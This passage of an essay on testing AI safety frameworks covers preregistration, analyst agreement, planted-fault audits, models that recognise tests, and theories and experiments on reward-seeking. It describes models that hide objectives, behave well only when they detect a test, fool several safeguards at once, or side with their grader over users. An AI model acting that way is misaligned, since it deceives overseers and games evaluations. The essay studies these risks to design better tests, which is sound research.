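Even invented numbers like these are useful before an experiment. Working through them shows that nobody would learn anything about this dispute from a model that stalls in every run, so the two sides might look for an order that models are less likely to meet by stalling. The supporters can also decide which result would count as a failure. If the model really complies 5% of the time, seven or more compliant runs out of 50 would happen about 1% of the time, so the supporters can agree to admit that the claim failed for this model if at least seven runs comply.

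### Having someone else apply the rules

People other than the framework's supporters should score the runs. One group of analysts can read a description of each run with the outcome removed and work out what the framework implies will happen. Another group can classify the outcomes without knowing the predictions. Neither group can then adjust its judgments to make the predictions match the outcomes.

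How far analysts agree shows how much of the binding the written rules have done. Suppose two analysts classify the 50 transcripts and agree on 40 of them, or 80%. If each finds goal protection in 70% of transcripts, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

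A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At 0.52, the analysts are still inventing some of the rules during scoring, and the supporters should rewrite the rules using practice transcripts before the real test. A high kappa is necessary but doesn't show that the analysts are right, since two people with the same training, or two copies of the same language model, can share a mistake.

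### What a rival adds

In autumn 2026 a research group held a contest between theories of how training in one trait spreads to others. The group had fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24. Entrants could either upload numerical predictions or write down how they thought the spread worked, in which case Claude turned their document into numerical predictions. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes the results. The outside entries in those results all arrived before the group published its data.

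The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted effects come in the same order as the real ones and about 0 if the predictions carry no information. The highest possible score was about 0.85. All 16 entries, which included theories from the group's own paper, scored at least 0.19. If only one had been tested, its author could have reported that it beat chance. Comparing all 16 showed that beating chance was easy and that no theory was clearly ahead.

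The contest also shows how a small gap in the rules can change which entry wins. An entry called Quine left 672 predictions blank. The organiser had meant a blank to count as a prediction of no effect, but the scoring program ignored blanks. Quine came first with 0.36 when blanks were ignored, but fifth with 0.28 when they counted as no effect. Under that second rule, a theory based on human psychology led with 0.30. The organiser published both rankings and called Quine the best outside entry, which it was under either rule.

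Letting Claude write the predictions stopped the theorists from adjusting them, but Claude then had to decide how the theory's terms applied to each case. Giving the same theory document to Claude several times, or to different language models, would measure how much of the prediction came from the theory and how much from the model interpreting it.

### Deciding what a failure will change

A failed test has little effect if nobody agreed beforehand on what it would change. The framework's supporters might commit to withdrawing the claim, limiting it to certain models, or no longer using it for some purpose, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release.

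Lakatos wanted people to give young research programmes more leeway than this seems to allow. A framework's supporters can ask for that leeway openly by recording that they are still exploring. A good fit then suggests what to test next but does not count as evidence. Or they can record that they will revise the framework after a failure, but drop it after three failures or two years. Until the framework has passed a test, nobody should rely on it for a decision that could do serious harm.

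### Objections to preregistration

Some evidence from medicine suggests that recording plans makes a difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

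Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that preregistration does little for a weak theory, because a test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the prediction, and writing the prediction down does not strengthen that link. They are right, and this matters a great deal for verbal frameworks. If nothing in the goal-protection claim implies 55% rather than 15%, its supporters have registered a guess, and a correct guess is better evidence for their judgement than for the claim. Having independent analysts derive the predictions helps, because they will disagree if the framework implies nothing definite.

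Registering a prediction is a weaker safeguard in AI than in medicine because AI experiments are so quick. A drug trial takes years, so nobody can run one in secret and then register it. A researcher can query a language model 50 times in an afternoon, see what happens, and register the "prediction" the next morning with a genuine date. An outsider can prevent this by choosing the prompts after registration, or by running the test on a model that the researcher has never been able to use.

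Despite critics' fears, researchers with a plan can still follow up surprises, as long as they report that they did not expect them.

### Telling real results from invented ones

Betley's team mixed made-up results with its real ones when it asked researchers how surprising the results were. A similar mix can test whether a framework helps people tell real results from made-up ones.

An organiser collects 20 experiments whose results nobody has published. For each one, the organiser tosses a coin and writes down the real result if it lands heads, or a plausible invented one, such as an effect in the opposite direction, if it lands tails. Users of the framework read each set-up with its supposed result and judge whether it is real. If they can use the framework to explain the invented results as easily as the real ones, they can only guess which are real.

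They must not know how many results are real. If they knew that ten were, they could work out some of the answers by elimination. With separate coin tosses, even someone who calls everything real has exactly a 50% chance on each item. The probability of guessing at least 15 correctly is:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The six numbers on top count the ways of getting 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. A pass mark of 15 is therefore demanding, but it is also easy for a fairly good framework to miss. The table compares it with a longer test that has about the same chance of passing a guesser:

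| Users' real accuracy on each item | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 | Chance of 33 or more out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 13% | 24% |
| 70% | 42% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |

Users who are right 70% of the time have learned something useful, but they would fail the shorter, 20-item test more than half the time. So failing it is weak evidence against a framework unless its supporters had claimed an accuracy of 80% or more.

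A pass also needs careful interpretation if good frameworks are rare, a point Bayesians often raise against severe testing. Suppose only one framework in 100 gives its users 80% accuracy, and users of the rest can only guess. Of 10,000 frameworks, about 80 of the 100 good ones would pass, along with about 205 of the 9,900 useless ones. A framework that passed would have only a 28% chance of being good. A second pass on 20 new experiments would raise this to about 94%, so an organiser should reserve some experiments for a second test.

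Users may also score well because their experience with language models, rather than the framework, helps them predict what the models do. The organiser should therefore give the same items to equally experienced people who don't use the framework, and to users of a rival framework. If the framework's users get 15 right and the others get 14, the framework has added very little.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this type in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They altered the findings in summaries of neuroscience papers and asked human experts and language models to pick the original version. The experts chose correctly about 63% of the time, and the models about 81%. The models could score well without stating any theory. A high score therefore shows that the judge had useful information about this sort of experiment, but it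 can't show that a framework's causal explanation is correct, since two frameworks with different explanations may predict the same results.

### Planting known faults

For a company's safety assessment, it is more useful to measure how often it misses a real danger. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and planting faults to see whether the methods find them is a direct way to test this.

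An outside group prepares 30 known faults. It might insert a record of a break-in among ordinary transcripts, switch off part of a monitoring system, or train a model to hide an ability. The assessors know that someone may plant faults, but not how many, where or when. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of this kind. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data.

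If the assessors catch all 30 faults, the natural estimate of their miss rate is zero, but 30 successes can't establish that. To find the highest miss rate m that is still reasonably compatible with the result, a statistician can look for the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If the assessors catch all 30 faults, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 10%, or 3 divided by the number of faults. If they miss two, the estimated miss rate is 6.7% and the upper bound is nearly 20%. To get the bound down to 1%, they would have to catch about 300 faults without missing any.

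These figures assume that the faults are independent. The company learns little more from thirty versions of one fault than from a single fault, because an assessor who notices the trick will catch them all. The company also needs to count false alarms. An assessor who flags every system will catch every planted fault, so the group should include some sound systems and record how many of them the assessor flags.

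Planting many faults can make an assessment look better than it is. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, roughly as airport staff look for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Safety staff who meet a fault in every second file may likewise search harder than they would in an ordinary month, so the group should spread its faults thinly over normal work.

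The main limit is that people can plant only the faults they think of. The 9.5% bound applies to faults like the 30 planted, and a company whose assessors caught every planted break-in might still miss a model that slowly misleads the company's researchers. Asking several groups with different ideas about AI risk to supply the faults would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Models that notice the test

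The more often a model recognises tests, the weaker the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, it has about a 0.6% chance of behaving well in all 100 tests, so a clean record would be strong evidence that a model does not misbehave this often. If it recognises 80% of tests, the chance of a clean record rises to 37%. The 100 tests then provide only about as much evidence as 20 tests that the model did not recognise.

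Testers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by training a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then checking whether the assessment catches it. They can also run the same task at several levels of realism and record beforehand how they would interpret a difference. If misbehaviour rises as the task becomes more realistic, the clean results from the least realistic versions should count for little as evidence. If misbehaviour stays level, anyone who still attributes the good behaviour to test recognition needs other evidence.

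Rare catastrophes are harder to test for. Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 uses without one, in conditions that match real use, and nobody can allow even one failure if it would kill many people. Testers can instead examine the failures that would have to come before a disaster. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, they can plant 300 faults for each safeguard, and catching all of them would put each miss rate below 1%. Multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million, but only if the safeguards fail independently. A model that fools one safeguard might fool all three, so testers also need faults that attack the safeguards together.

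### Expectations that recent AI research could see refuted

Ulurmak and Kurban offer a framework that treats unreliable benchmarks and misaligned models as forms of one problem. In both cases, people optimise a proxy, such as a test score or a training reward, and it drifts away from what it was supposed to represent. The idea comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

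In a loose form this could explain almost any disappointment, because after a model fails, someone can usually find a score that had looked fine. Ulurmak and Kurban add two requirements that make it harder to misuse. Someone has to measure the target independently of the proxy. And a symptom does not identify its cause. They borrow four candidate causes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

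- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target in the usual range but not at extreme values.
- Causal: the proxy and the target go together, but raising one does not raise the other.
- Adversarial: someone games the proxy.

An analyst who blames one of these causes has to show that it affected the result. If the cause was luck, for instance, the top-scoring models should do worse when someone reruns the same test.

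A company could test the general idea by training a model for a benchmark and measuring it on new private tasks of the same kind. Suppose the benchmark score rises from 60% to 90%. If the score on the private tasks rises from 58% to only 65%, the proxy and the target have diverged. If it rises to 88%, they have not, and the expectation of divergence has failed. The framework does not state how large a gap a given amount of optimisation should produce, so anyone running this test would have to choose a figure beforehand. Ulurmak and Kurban describe their comparison of ten models as exploratory and present the framework as a way to clarify hypotheses.

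In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a more definite claim. They propose an AI, called a Predictor, that estimates how probable statements are without trying to bring anything about. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes more than a set amount of harm when it operates behind a safety filter. To cause that much harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among the Predictors that training could start from, and that nothing in the training favours them.

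No experiment can refute a valid proof, so the test has to target the proof's assumptions. The safety argument depends most on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare. A harmful plan might get through only if a Predictor underestimated danger on ten questions. If each error had an independent probability of 10%, the plan would get through once in ten billion times. If a single hidden flaw caused all ten errors, it could get through once in ten. Researchers could train many small Predictors by the proposed method and count how often their errors on related questions are in the same direction. Finding coordinated errors much more often than the assumption allows would count against the safety argument.

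The framework's defenders could still argue that a failure doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from deliberate misuse and from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence, so a disaster that nobody could have anticipated is not a counterexample. These limits are reasonable, but testers need to write down beforehand how they will decide whether the mistakes behind a harmful answer were coordinated. They also need to write down how the training data will be prepared, since Bengio and colleagues specify requirements but no finished method. Otherwise, critics and defenders could disagree about whether a failed Predictor had been properly trained.

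### Testing a theory of reward-seeking

Some of the clearest expectations concern reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high score from whatever grades it and acts on that reasoning. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning should produce it. An AI model can earn reward by learning a separate trick for each training task, which helps mainly with that task, or by thinking about the grader, which may help with all of them. The hypothesis is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

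The simulations support this only under two conditions, that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average, and that this habit carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate tricks do. If an experiment with a real language model went the wrong way, a defender could blame either condition. *Physics of RL* proposes a good answer to that, which is to build small experiments in which researchers measure or set the advantage and the carry-over before they vary the training. It also lists results to look for:

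| Experiment | Expected if the mathematical model is right |
|---|---|
| Train on one task at a time | Reward-seeking rises along an S-shaped curve, and faster where its advantage is larger |
| Test on tasks left out of training | Skill at reasoning about the grader carries over better than the tricks do |
| Train on several tasks together | Reward-seeking takes over from a weaker starting tendency |

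Any of these could fail. Commenters on the proposal gave two possible reasons: drives specific to one situation might be easier to learn, and thinking about the grader takes effort that the mathematical model leaves out.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The paper reports checking this account on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. If the pressures add up to the observed change by definition, confirming that they do tests only the measurements, and the theory could not have failed the check. Researchers could test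 the theory by measuring the pressures early in training and forecasting how common the trait will be at the end.

In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a related finding, that versions of the model o3 sided more with their grader the longer they had trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

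This counts against the simple claim that reinforcement learning makes models side with their graders. It does not refute the July result, which was about a different model, or the December theory, which does not imply that every model will seek reward. A supporter can reply that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform, and there is some support for this in the theory, where the variety of training matters. To test this reply, someone could train copies of Olmo on 5, 20 and 80 kinds of task, using the same total computing power for each copy, after checking that thinking about the grader helps on those tasks and carries over between them. The reply would fail if the copies trained on 80 kinds of task sided with the grader no more than the copies trained on 5.
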